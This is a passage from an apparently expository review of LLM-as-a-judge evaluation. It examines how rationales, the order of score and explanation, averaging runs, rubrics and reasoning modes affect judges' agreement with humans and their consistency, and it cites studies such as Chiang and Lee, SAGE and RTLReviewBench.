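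Wang and colleagues' results don't fully fit this account, which implies that rationales should help most when scoring requires working something out. On the Reasoning part of RewardBench, with single-answer scoring and the mean, Llama scored 81.9% without a rationale and 70.2% with one, while GPT-4o scored 88.0% without and 87.0% with. A brief explanation may not be enough to check a long solution.

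A more direct test is to compare the model's answers with the way people split. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) compares the answer distributions of seven open reasoning models, before and after reasoning, with the distribution of human labels in ChaosNLI, where 100 people labelled each item. For most items, they judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Reasoning concentrated the probability on one answer, as it did for Wang and colleagues' judges. But it also brought the distribution closer to the human one in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset. On one dataset, most models moved closer even though five of the seven became less accurate at picking the majority label.

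So a narrower distribution doesn't always represent human opinion less accurately. The improvements were mostly small, though, and the comparison may overstate the benefit of reasoning. These models learned to reason before answering, so the answers they are made to give before reasoning are probably a poor guide to what an ordinary model would give without a rationale. When Chen and colleagues gave one model's reasoning to another, the reasoning almost entirely determined which answer was most likely, while the receiving model had much more influence on how the remaining probability was divided.

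People who want to know where human raters would disagree can also ask the model directly. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, had models predict what share of people would, for example, label a post as hate speech. Asking for the share gave better predictions than sampling the model's own label ten times and counting the results, and on the most disputed items it did better in 98% of the comparisons. The variation between a model's runs was therefore a poor estimate of the variation between people.

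On those disputed items, step-by-step reasoning improved ordinary chat models' predictions of the split in 70% of comparisons. Models trained to reason on problems with a single correct answer beat their ordinary counterparts in only 18%. Reasoning about how people might disagree can apparently preserve information that would be lost in a rationale for one label, although this experiment measured predictions about people, not the spread of the judge's own scores.

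Some information about uncertainty also seems to remain inside the model after it has reasoned. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes a probe, a simple statistical model trained on a reasoning judge's internal activations, that estimates how likely the verdict is to be right. Its estimates were better calibrated than those from repeated runs and took about a tenth of the computing power. The probe needs access to those activations, which users of commercial models don't have.

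### One rationale or an average of several

With a score-only prompt, a single run is enough to calculate the mean score if the company running the model reveals the probabilities. The calculation doesn't draw a score at random, so repeated runs give almost the same mean however wide the distribution is. The score-only judge in the invented example would report 4.0 every time. Using the mean may therefore improve agreement between repeated runs more than a rationale could.

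A rationale-first judge needs several runs, because each run gives only the score that follows from one rationale. If the runs are independent, averaging n of them divides the total variance by n. In the example where half the rationales lead to a 3 and half to a 5, a single run is always one point away from the average of 4. The standard deviation falls to 0.5 for the average of four runs and 0.25 for the average of 16. Using the score probabilities within each run would help very little, because the score barely varies once the rationale is fixed. Dadkhahi and colleagues also found that weighting verdicts by their probabilities added little, so they counted the verdicts instead.

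Wang and colleagues didn't average over several rationales, so it's unclear how much of the loss in accuracy comes from relying on just one. The five-run averages from Yamauchi and colleagues suggest that a good part of it could, since a rationale never noticeably lowered GPT-4o's correlation with human scores there. But GPT-4o's loss was small to begin with. The small models lost far more, so sampling ten or so rationales per answer from each of them would be a much better test.

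Averaging has a large effect on current models too. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had GPT-5.4 score four answers to each of 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, with the model's built-in reasoning switched off. The judge was right if the correct answer got the highest score, and a tie for the highest score counted as a mistake. Accuracy was 71.7% with one run per answer and 81.5% with the average of eight runs. Most of the gain came with the first three runs. Ties fell from 20.4% to 4.5%, so breaking ties could account for the whole improvement. A clear standard still helped, as one extra sentence about what to look for in each kind of question raised the eight-run accuracy to 83.6%.

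How the runs are combined also matters. A majority vote treats a 5–4 split like a 9–0 split, so it discards the spread between runs, much as taking the most likely score discards the spread within a single run. Dadkhahi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare pairs of answers, with ties allowed, and combined the verdicts using a formula that uses all the votes for each side and for a tie. On the factuality questions in RewardBench 2, going from four runs to 12 raised the formula's accuracy from 53.6% to 56.6%, while the accuracy of a majority vote fell from 45.0% to 42.4%. More than half of these pairs were really ties, but majority voting produced a tie only about 6% of the time. The formula had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to human labels for 5% of the items.

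Detecting smaller differences between answers takes more runs. In Yagubyan's 50-run experiment, 44.7% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeats of the same question. A single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points, while the average gaps between the competing answers were 0.19 to 0.36 points. Averaging 16 runs would cut the margin to 0.3, which is still about as large as the gaps.

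After that, the choice of judge is likely to matter more than further runs. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores varied two to four times as much across three judges as across ten runs of one judge, and further runs can't remove the differences between judges. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) recommends combining two or three models for this reason, and more when the task is highly subjective. It also reports that lowering a model's reasoning effort had no meaningful effect on its accuracy in judging whether answers were correct.

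## Giving the reasons before or after the score

When Chiang and Lee tested ChatGPT in 2023, asking it to explain each score afterwards brought its ratings much closer to human ratings than asking for the score alone, even though an explanation can't influence a score that the model has already written. The ratings were almost as close as when the model gave its reasons first. Later experiments on order have given mixed results, and only one compared the two orders for agreement across repeated runs.

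### ChatGPT's ratings of summaries and chat replies

Chiang and Lee used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, to rate two collections of texts that people had already rated. SummEval contains 1,600 machine-written summaries of 100 news articles, and Topical-Chat contains 360 conversational replies. The model rated each text 20 times at temperature 1. Chiang and Lee averaged the 20 ratings and calculated how well the averages correlated with the human ratings, so they measured the model's agreement with people, not how consistent its ratings were across runs.

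They compared four prompts with the same task description and criteria. Three were the score-only, score-first and rationale-first forms. The fourth, called free text, asked a question such as "How coherent is the summary?" and let ChatGPT answer as it liked. These are the Pearson correlations for SummEval:

| Quality of the summary | Score-only | Free text | Score-first | Rationale-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
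| Coherence | 0.344 | 0.460 | 0.557 | 0.635 |
| Consistency | 0.328 | 0.476 | 0.473 | 0.537 |
| Fluency | 0.361 | 0.477 | 0.451 | 0.479 |
| Relevance | 0.353 | 0.324 | 0.509 | 0.444 |

("Consistency" here is a property of the summary, namely whether it sticks to the facts in the article. It has nothing to do with how consistently ChatGPT rates.)

The average correlation over the four qualities was 0.35 for score-only, 0.50 for score-first and 0.52 for rationale-first. Most of the improvement over score-only therefore appeared even when the reasons came after the score. Chiang and Lee recommend always asking for an explanation, but they don't recommend one order over the other.

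On Topical-Chat, asking for a score followed by reasons, instead of a score alone, raised the correlation from 0.408 to 0.524 for naturalness and from 0.358 to 0.580 for groundedness, which is whether the reply uses a fact supplied with the conversation. The gains for coherence (0.443 to 0.477) and engagingness (0.557 to 0.567) were small.

The rationale-first figures for Topical-Chat look better still, at 0.573 for naturalness, 0.486 for coherence, 0.628 for engagingness and 0.725 for groundedness, but they may be wrong. The paper's main table for this collection gives identical values of a second measure, Kendall's tau, for the two explained forms, which looks like a copying error. The Pearson figures may contain another, because when an appendix recalculates the correlations within each conversation instead of across the whole collection, every row changes except the rationale-first one,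 which is identical to three decimal places. If that row belongs in the appendix, it should be compared with the score-first figures there, and it beats them on only two of the four qualities.

### Why a later explanation might help

Chiang and Lee suggest that when ChatGPT has to explain a rating, it tends to give one that is easy to explain, and that ratings close to the human ones are easier to explain. For the complaint about the smashed glasses, a 3 or a 4 would be easier to defend than a 1, so the instruction to explain, which is already in the prompt when the model gives its score, could make a 1 less likely.

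A simpler explanation is that any change to a prompt shifts the scores, and the score-only wording happened to work badly. The free-text results support this. The free-text prompt didn't tell ChatGPT to explain its rating, and its replies mostly contained just a number, like its score-only replies. Yet the correlations for coherence, consistency and fluency were 0.12 to 0.15 higher than with the score-only prompt. For consistency and fluency, free text did at least as well as score-first, so a request for an explanation isn't needed to account for those gains. Score-first still did much better on coherence and relevance, where Chiang and Lee's suggestion is more plausible.

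Verdicts also change when the prompt stays the same. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 questions at temperature 0. Rerunning the same prompt changed the outcome (a win, a tie or a loss) on 21.2% of the questions. Telling the judge to put accuracy first raised that share by 6.7 percentage points. Without the reruns, someone comparing the two prompts would have attributed all the changes to the new wording, when most of them were noise.

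An experiment could test whether asking for an explanation after the score improves the score, or whether the difference comes only from the prompt's wording. The shop could ask for a score alone, a score followed by an explanation, or a score followed by a French translation of the complaint. It would word each request in ten different ways, and its software would stop the model right after the score so that all the outputs looked alike. If asking for an explanation helps, scores from the ten "explain" prompts should agree with the staff's ratings better than scores from the ten "translate" prompts. If only the wording matters, the prompts within each group should differ about as much as the groups do. Running each prompt several times would also show whether asking for an explanation makes the scores more repeatable. Nobody seems to have run this experiment.

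### When the temperature or the wording changes

Chiang and Lee also checked whether their result held with a lower temperature and an extra instruction at the start of the prompt. The instruction, taken from earlier work at Anthropic, described the model as a helpful, honest and polite assistant. The score-only prompt in this test also included G-Eval's list of evaluation steps. The table gives the SummEval correlations averaged over the four qualities.

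| Form | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 0.3 | Extra instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-only, with evaluation steps | 0.386 | 0.318 | 0.293 | 0.278 |
| Score-first | 0.498 | 0.473 | 0.485 | 0.486 |
| Rationale-first | 0.523 | 0.472 | 0.446 | 0.493 |

Both explained forms stayed well ahead of score-only throughout, and Chiang and Lee conclude that both are more robust. That is clearly true of score-first. Rationale-first held up well against the extra instruction, but at temperature 0.3 it lost 0.077, not much less than the 0.093 that score-only lost. Some of these losses may come from averaging fewer ratings, since the first column uses 20 per summary and the others use five. (Chiang and Lee also tried telling ChatGPT to act as a paid human evaluator, but the score-first figures for that prompt are identical to those for temperature 0.7, so they may be another copying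 error.)

This robustness is in the correlation for a whole collection of summaries, which can stay the same while the ratings of individual summaries change.

### Order can move the whole scale

Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) found in *LLM as a Scorer* that whether the reasons came before or after the score could change how high the scores were. They had four OpenAI models rate 25 sets of computer-generated dialogues, ten times for each prompt. Every set had at least one known problem, such as repetition or a contradiction between dialogues. Scores ran from 1 for no problems to 10 for severe ones. The table gives the mean scores and standard deviations.

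| Model | Score-only | Score-first | Rationale-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 4.03 ± 1.16 | 4.66 ± 1.15 | 5.78 ± 1.42 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | 4.51 ± 1.19 | 5.49 ± 1.22 | 7.66 ± 0.81 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 3.13 ± 1.10 | 3.26 ± 1.11 | 5.34 ± 1.22 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 6.74 ± 1.24 | 7.69 ± 1.06 | 7.54 ± 0.95 |

Three of the models gave the dialogues lower scores when they wrote their reasons first. For the June version of GPT-4, being asked to explain made almost no difference to the score (3.13 against 3.26), but giving the reasons first raised it by two points. The November version gave a higher score when asked to explain, but the order had no real effect.

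Even that last result depends on the format of the prompt. The prompts behind the November GPT-3.5 row included an example of the output, while those behind the other rows described it. With an example instead of a description, the November GPT-4's score-only mean was 8.18, higher than either of its means with an explanation. This change of format had nothing to do with reasons, yet it moved the score-only mean by 1.4 points, more than asking for an explanation after the score did. The duller explanation of Chiang and Lee's result would predict this.

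The reasons were similar in both orders, so the June GPT-4 apparently found much the same faults either way but gave a lower score when the score came first. One of the prompt's five special rules was to give more weight to the number of problems than to their impact. When Chen and colleagues removed all five rules in a test on one set of dialogues, most scores fell and the differences between the prompts shrank. Perhaps listing the problems first made it easier to follow a rule about counting them. If so, the higher scores would follow the prompt more closely, but nobody compared them with human scores.

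Writing the reasons first could change the average score without making the ratings more consistent. If it added two points to every score, repeated runs would agree as often as before and Krippendorff's alpha wouldn't change. The standard deviations also don't show whether consistency improved. With the reasons first, they rose for both June models and fell for both November models, and the paper doesn't make clear how much of the spread comes from repeated runs and how much from real differences between the dialogue sets.

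A shift in level can easily make ratings inconsistent, though. If the shop changed the order of its prompt halfway through the year and scores rose by a point, complaints that used to get a 3 would get a 4 and qualify for its automatic refund. The shop would have to rescore the old complaints or move the threshold.

### Explaining the task once

A model can also explain the task instead of each rating. *SEEval* (Wu, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) borrows this idea from research showing that students often learn better when they explain new material to themselves. The model first writes its own interpretation of the rating task and relates the task to prior knowledge. SEEval then includes that text in the prompt for every item, much as G-Eval does with its evaluation steps.

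Wu and colleagues compared SEEval with G-Eval and with Chiang and Lee's rationale-first prompt, using one run per text at temperature 0. The table shows average correlations with human ratings (Pearson for Topical-Chat and Spearman, which compares rankings, for SummEval).

| Judge | Topical-Chat: G-Eval | Topical-Chat: rationale-first | Topical-Chat: SEEval | SummEval: G-Eval | SummEval: rationale-first | SummEval: SEEval |
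|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.575 | 0.639 | 0.653 | 0.487 | 0.496 | 0.524 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.683 | 0.659 | 0.690 | 0.536 | 0.537 | 0.562 |
| Command R+ | 0.597 | 0.555 | 0.636 | 0.505 | 0.462 | 0.521 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.665 | 0.691 | 0.700 | 0.520 | 0.547 | 0.564 |

SEEval ranked first every time, though often by a small margin. The G-Eval columns are also relevant to the question of order. The original G-Eval prompt asks only for scores, but in both of the G-Eval outputs that Wu and colleagues print, Claude 3 Sonnet gives a score and then explains it. If those outputs are typical, the columns show score-first results, and rationale-first did not consistently beat them. It was ahead in five of the eight comparisons, once by only 0.001, and behind in three. The printed SEEval outputs also put the score first.

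In one of those examples, a judge matched the human score for a poor reason. The human raters gave a summary of an article about a whale's record migration 2 out of 5 for consistency. G-Eval gave it a 5, the rationale-first method a 3 and SEEval a 2. But according to SEEval's explanation, the summary was factually correct and lost points for leaving things out, which the definition of consistency doesn't mention. The human raters may have marked it down because it describes the journey as a round trip and the article doesn't.

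Wu and colleagues think SEEval works well in a single run because the model follows the same steps each time, but this is a guess, since they didn't measure agreement between repeat runs. On Topical-Chat, averaging 20 runs at temperature 1 helped Claude 3 Sonnet more with rationale-first (0.639 to 0.668) than with SEEval (0.653 to 0.663). This is weak evidence that SEEval's single ratings were less noisy.

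### Newer tests of order

*CLEV* (2025), a study of judges that check factual answers against a reference, found the same pattern as Chiang and Lee. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the order made no significant difference to accuracy or agreement with humans, although the paper gives no figures for this. When the judge gave no explanation at all, 13% of its verdicts changed on repetition, and its agreement with human verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, fell from 0.95 to 0.72. In a separate test with explanations, none of 100 verdicts changed over five runs.

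A short appendix in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports, again without figures, that ratings from the open model OLMo2-32B agreed better with human annotations when the score came first. Because the researchers only wanted the scores, this order also let them cut the output from about 150 tokens per rating to 10.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the one direct comparison of consistency. Two models, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, judged whether answers to medical and scientific questions met each item of a rubric, repeating each true-or-false verdict five times under each form of the prompt. Verdicts agreed most across runs when the prompt asked for only a score. This is the opposite of the *CLEV* result, and it suggests that a rationale can add variation between runs even when the verdict has only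 two possible values.

Zhang and colleagues also reran the judges with a stricter and a more lenient standard of evidence and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. In seven of eight settings, verdicts stayed the same most often when the judge gave its score first. This may not be a strength, because a judge told to "count a requirement as met only if the answer states it directly" ought to change some of its verdicts, and one that writes its reasons first has more opportunity to apply the instruction. Rewording a rubric without changing its meaning would be a fairer test of consistency.

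Score-first was also the most accurate form in five of the eight settings, measured against a majority vote of three stronger models. It correctly recognised more of the rubric items that an answer satisfied than rationale-first did, but missed more of the failures, so order again changed how lenient the judge was. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then score to match it.

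In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), weak judges benefited from writing their reasons first. The judges had to decide whether a piece of chip-design code met its specification. Mahmud used 114 designs, each with a correct and a faulty version, and showed the judge one version at a time. For three models, Mahmud varied the order of reasons and verdict separately from the amount of explanation. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

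| Requested output | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, then a short explanation | 69.7 | 71.9 | 78.9 |
| Verdict, then a step-by-step check | 67.1 | 68.9 | 80.7 |
| Short explanation, then verdict | 77.6 | 81.6 | 85.1 |
| Step-by-step check, then verdict | 86.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 |

Moving a short explanation before the verdict added about 8 points on average. Asking for a long check after the verdict, instead of a short explanation, added nothing. This counts against Chiang and Lee's idea that a model rates better when it is told to explain its rating afterwards, since asking for a more demanding explanation should have helped more. It doesn't refute the idea, because even the prompt in the first row asked for some explanation, and Mahmud didn't test a prompt that asked only for a score.

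When the verdict came first, the models contradicted themselves in 15 replies, giving a verdict and then reaching the opposite conclusion after working through the code. For example, Gemma 4 called one module correct and then explained that the module performed the wrong logical operation. When the reasons came first, the verdicts in all 15 cases were correct.

The task may explain why these results differ from Zhang and colleagues'. Checking a circuit means following signals through several steps before reaching a verdict, while checking whether an answer mentions a side effect often only requires reading it. GPT-4.1 became more lenient when it did a step-by-step check first, whereas Chen and colleagues' judges had become harsher. It rejected 19.3% of correct modules instead of 58.8%, but accepted 8.8% of faulty ones instead of 1.8%.

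For the strongest current models, order hardly mattered. Claude Haiku 5.5 was right 97.4% of the time either way, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 96.9% to 98.2%. GPT-5.4 gained 4.8 points, but the gain was not statistically significant after Mahmud corrected for the number of models tested. Some of these models reason before answering, regardless of what the prompt requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so visibly, writing prose before the verdict in about two-thirds of its replies to the verdict-first prompt.

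Mahmud also ran three of the models five times each at temperature 0.7 with the verdict first. All five verdicts agreed on 93% to 94% of modules, even for GPT-5.4, which was right only about 84% of the time. Mahmud didn't repeat the runs with the reasons first, so these runs can't show whether that order would have made the verdicts more repeatable.

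## Comparing two answers with less and with more reasoning

A model that compares two answers should prefer the same one whichever it reads first. Explaining the verdict before giving it usually makes models more consistent in this way when one answer is clearly better. When the answers are close in quality, the explanation makes some models more consistent and others less consistent.

Most of the evidence comes from SAGE, a test of LLM judges that Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* SAGE measures how consistent a judge's verdicts are when the order of the answers changes, which should not matter, and whether the verdicts form a coherent ranking.

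### Every pair in both orders

Feng and colleagues took 650 questions, some from RewardBench 2 and some from real conversations with chatbots, and collected six answers to each. Each judge compared all 15 possible pairs of answers to a question twice, once in each order. The answers came from six models of very different ability in the easy version, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six in the hard version. The judge could pick either answer or declare a tie, and under the main prompt it had to explain before giving the verdict.

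The first of their two measures is the reversal rate, the share of pairs on which swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict, including from a win to a tie. The second is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed.

Suppose the shop asks two judges to compare three draft replies to the complaint about the glasses. The first letter in each cell below is the winner when the replies appear in the order named, and the second is the winner when the order is swapped.

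| Pair | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A, A | A, A |
| B and C | B, B | B, B |
| A and C | A, C | C, C |
| Reversal rate | 1/3 | 0 |
| Fewest changes for a ranking | 1 | 2 |

The first judge picks whichever of A and C is presented first. Changing its verdict when C comes first gives the ranking A, B, C. The second judge picks the same answer in either order, but it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so no ranking fits. Making its verdicts fit a ranking requires changing both verdicts on one of the pairs.

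The two measures overlap a lot, so the reversal rate contains most of the information. Every reversed pair needs at least one change, so the second measure is always at least the number of reversed pairs. On hard questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reversed on 25.0% of pairs, or 3.75 out of 15, and its verdicts needed 4.08 changes, so reversals accounted for all but about 0.3 of a change per question. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), which had six small models compare how easy texts are for students to read, also found that circular preferences closely tracked reversals, with a correlation of 0.928.

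Random sampling explains few of the reversals. Qwen3 4B reversed on 37.9% of hard pairs at both temperature 0.1 and temperature 0.9. In a separate test that repeated each comparison 20 times, Feng and colleagues found that a single verdict had at least a 97% chance of matching the judge's most common one. A judge can apparently give the same verdict almost every time when the answers are in one order and still give a different verdict when they are swapped.

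Twenty graduate students also compared answers to a sample of 50 questions, and their verdicts reversed on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. Of the 13 models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and (narrowly) Qwen3 235B reversed less often than the students on the hard pairs. But Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different students, so the students' figures include ordinary differences of opinion. Two students with opposite preferences would produce a reversal even if neither changed their mind. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how consistent one careful person would be.

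### Taking the explanation away

Feng and colleagues then repeated the whole test, but prompted the judges to give only a verdict. The table shows the reversal rates in per cent.

| Judge | Easy, explanation first | Easy, verdict only | Hard, explanation first | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 8.2 | 25.0 | 24.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7 | 9.5 | 26.9 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 9.8 | 10.6 | 33.1 | 35.0 |
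| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5 | 14.2 | 39.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.6 | 12.9 | 38.8 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 13.3 | 19.1 | 41.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3 | 15.2 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 46.7 | 34.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.0 | 14.1 | 46.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 16.2 | 18.0 | 41.3 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4 | 15.2 | 50.2 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 | 36.4 | 57.3 | 62.5 |
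| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9 | 29.6 | 46.4 | 55.9 |

On easy pairs, ten of the 13 judges became less consistent without the explanation. Most of the changes were small, though, and Llama 3.1 8B accounts for more than half of the total increase in inconsistency. On hard pairs, seven judges got worse and six got better. Qwen3 30B worsened most. Its reversal rate rose by 57%, and the number of changes needed for a coherent ranking rose by 52%, from 6.4 to 9.8. DeepSeek-V3 improved, with a quarter fewer reversals.

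The table only partly supports Feng and colleagues' conclusion that weaker models need the explanation on hard pairs while the best ones can manage without it. Without the explanation, the two strongest Gemini models held steady and several weak models got worse. But Qwen3 4B, a much smaller relative of Qwen3 30B, was unaffected, and GPT-4o mini, one of the least consistent judges on hard pairs, improved. A model's strength seems to be a poor predictor of how the explanation will affect its consistency. Chance in the sampling doesn't explain these results, since the reversal rates of two judges had standard deviations of only 0.1 to 0.3 points over ten runs of the test.

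On easy pairs of answers to mathematics questions, removing the explanation increased reversals for 12 of the 13 judges, but on hard pairs it reduced them for nine. The easy set's answers came from strong and weak models, so many pairs probably contained one right and one wrong solution, and working through them would show which was right. In the hard set, both solutions may often have been right. A judge that gives a quick verdict can then call a tie in both orders, while one that must explain its verdict may find a difference that depends on which solution it read first. Counting the ties under each prompt would test this conjecture.

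Ties are also a weakness of the test, because a judge that always declared a tie would have no reversals and a perfectly coherent ranking but would be useless. Judges that reversed less tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.89 across the 13 models between reversal rate and error rate on RewardBench 2 questions. This makes it unlikely that the best judges got their low reversal rates by declaring ties, but it doesn't show whether a fall in one model's reversals, such as DeepSeek-V3's, made that model a better judge.

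Feng and colleagues also checked whether judges, when comparing two answers directly, chose the one they scored higher when rating each separately. Even with explanations, GPT-5 Chat, the most consistent judge on this measure, did so for only 77.7% of easy pairs and 41.5% of hard ones. Without explanations, agreement fell for nine of the 13 judges on easy pairs but rose for nine on hard pairs, so explanations again helped mostly when the answers differed clearly.

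### One standard for every pair

A judge that explains its choice in one comparison can still use a different standard in the next. The shop's judge may favour the reply that offers new glasses when it compares A and B, then favour the warmer apology when it compares B and C. Both explanations would sound sensible. Feng and colleagues call this change of standard "situational preference".

When the judge wrote a rubric once for each question and used it for all 15 pairs, on hard pairs reversals fell by 16.1% and the changes needed for a coherent ranking fell by 11.0%. The judge wrote the rubric without human guidance, so the gain didn't come from telling it what people value. Holding the criteria fixed seems to improve consistency in a way that a fresh explanation for each pair doesn't.

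The account doesn't fit the numbers perfectly. If the main problem were criteria that shift from pair to pair, a fixed rubric should have been especially good at removing circular preferences. Qwen3 4B, for example, reversed on 5.8 of 15 hard pairs and needed 6.1 changes. For a judge like this, cuts of 16.1% and 11.0% would leave 4.9 reversed pairs and 5.4 changes, so the changes not due to reversals would rise from about 0.3 to 0.5. Perhaps the rubric mainly stops the criteria from shifting when the same two answers swap places. A control in which the judge writes a new rubric for every pair would also help, because writing a rubric might improve the verdicts even if the judge never reuses it.

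A larger comparison of prompts points in the same direction, though it measured agreement with humans and not consistency. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *REIFE*, tried 15 ways of comparing two answers on 25 open models, with every pair in both orders. These are some of the average accuracies:

| What the judge does | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Gives a verdict directly | 66.2 |
| Explains, then gives a verdict | 65.6 |
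| Explains nine times and takes a majority vote | 66.2 |
| Writes its own criteria for the task, then gives a verdict | 67.1 |
| Analyses each answer separately, then compares them | 67.9 |
| Debates with itself in several roles | 62.4 |

Explaining first made the judges slightly but significantly less accurate, while having them write criteria made them slightly more accurate. Several of the 25 models did little better than guessing, which makes the averages more similar. The best result from any model was 85.2% with an explanation and 84.8% without one. Still, simply asking for an explanation did surprisingly little for accuracy. This is compatible with the results for scoring single answers, where a rationale made GPT-4o more consistent mostly when the prompt lacked a clear standard.

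Feng and colleagues found a similar result for debate in SAGE. They used ChatEval, a system in which copies of one model take roles such as critic, psychologist and scientist and argue before giving a verdict. On easy pairs, debate raised Qwen3 4B's reversal rate from 12.9% to 33.4%. On hard pairs, Qwen3 30B's reversal rate was 64.9% without any explanation. Debate lowered it to 51.8%, but an ordinary explanation lowered it further, to 41.3%.

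In one of the debates, the copy that spoke first confidently claimed that no evidence linked the Chicxulub asteroid impact to tektites, a kind of natural glass. This was false, but the other two copies built on it, and the wrong answer won. When a model writes out more reasoning, it has more material to draw on, including its own mistakes.

### Judges that think first

Feng and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, at its low, medium and high reasoning settings to see whether a reasoning model judges more consistently when it reasons for longer. Both measures improved from low to high, but the researchers describe the effect as minor. Their self-written rubrics helped more.

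A clearer comparison comes from Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They used three small Qwen 3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, whose reasoning can be turned on or off. The same model could therefore judge the same RewardBench pairs with the same prompt in both modes. For the 4-billion model, they also made changes that shouldn't matter and recorded how consistent the verdicts were, in per cent:

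| Change | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order of the answers | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| Adding that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6 | 91.8 |
| Naming the author, for example as ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| Mentioning the author's gender, race or health | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Adding an irrelevant sentence about the author | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| Padding out the worse answer | 73.9 | 83.5 |
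| Average | 85.3 | 91.1 |

The benefit varied by type of question. When the order of the answers changed, consistency on reasoning questions (mostly mathematics and code) rose from 76.4% to 96.4%, which accounts for nearly two thirds of the average gain on that test. Consistency on ordinary chat questions stayed at 95.25%. The gain on reasoning questions resembles the result for SAGE's easy mathematics pairs, which also gave the model something to work out and usually had a right answer.

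Some of the gap may reflect more repeatable verdicts rather than less bias. The judges ran at temperature 0.7 with thinking off and 0.6 with it on, so some verdicts would have changed even if the prompt hadn't. If thinking made verdicts more repeatable in general, it would have raised the scores in every row of the table. Running the unchanged prompts twice would show how much of the improvement comes from repeatability.

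The study probably compares long reasoning with short reasoning, rather than with none. With thinking off, the 4-billion-parameter model used about 16% of its computation on chat questions to produce output. A bare verdict would need far less, so the model was most likely writing a short explanation. With thinking on, it used about four times as much computation on output for chat questions and seven times as much for reasoning questions. On this reading, long reasoning added quite a lot over short reasoning for a small model.

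Thinking also took less computation than adding examples to the prompt. It raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by 10.5 points with 1.8 times the computation. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt instead raised accuracy by 4.5 points with 8.2 times the computation, because the model had to read all the examples before every verdict. Even with thinking on, the smallest model scored below the 50% expected from random guessing on difficult chat questions and on safety questions.

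Safety questions were the exception for the larger models as well. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 95.3% with a rubric, 87.7% with thinking and 84.2% with neither. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to safety being a matter of policy, which a model can't work out by reasoning alone. That seems right, but the rubrics also contained much of the answer. The researchers wrote a separate one for each part of the test, and in the one for dangerous requests they told the judge that the correct behaviour was to refuse. A shop could write rubrics like that if it already knew the right outcome for each kind of complaint, but it would then have less need of a judge.

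### Repeating a verdict and keeping it when the order changes

Besides position bias, Norman and colleagues measured how often 17 judges reversed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. The table shows the reversal rate and test-retest reliability (Krippendorff's alpha over three to five runs) for five of these judges. JudgeBench has harder items, on subjects such as mathematics and coding, and its labels show which answer is correct.

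| Judge | MT-Bench, test-retest | MT-Bench, reversed (%) | JudgeBench, test-retest | JudgeBench, reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9 | 0.979 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5 | 0.978 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.959 | 12.7 | 0.896 | 38.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8 | 0.974 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 7.7 | 0.892 | 25.3 |

Qwen 3 8B, the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, reversed its verdicts five times as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro on that benchmark and 18 times as often on JudgeBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were the only judges that reversed clearly less often on JudgeBench, the harder of the two. Their verdicts also agreed best with JudgeBench's labels, so a likely reason is that they could usually tell which answer was correct, and the order of the answers then had little effect. SAGE's hard pairs are different because the two answers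 may be about equally good, and even strong models give inconsistent verdicts on them.

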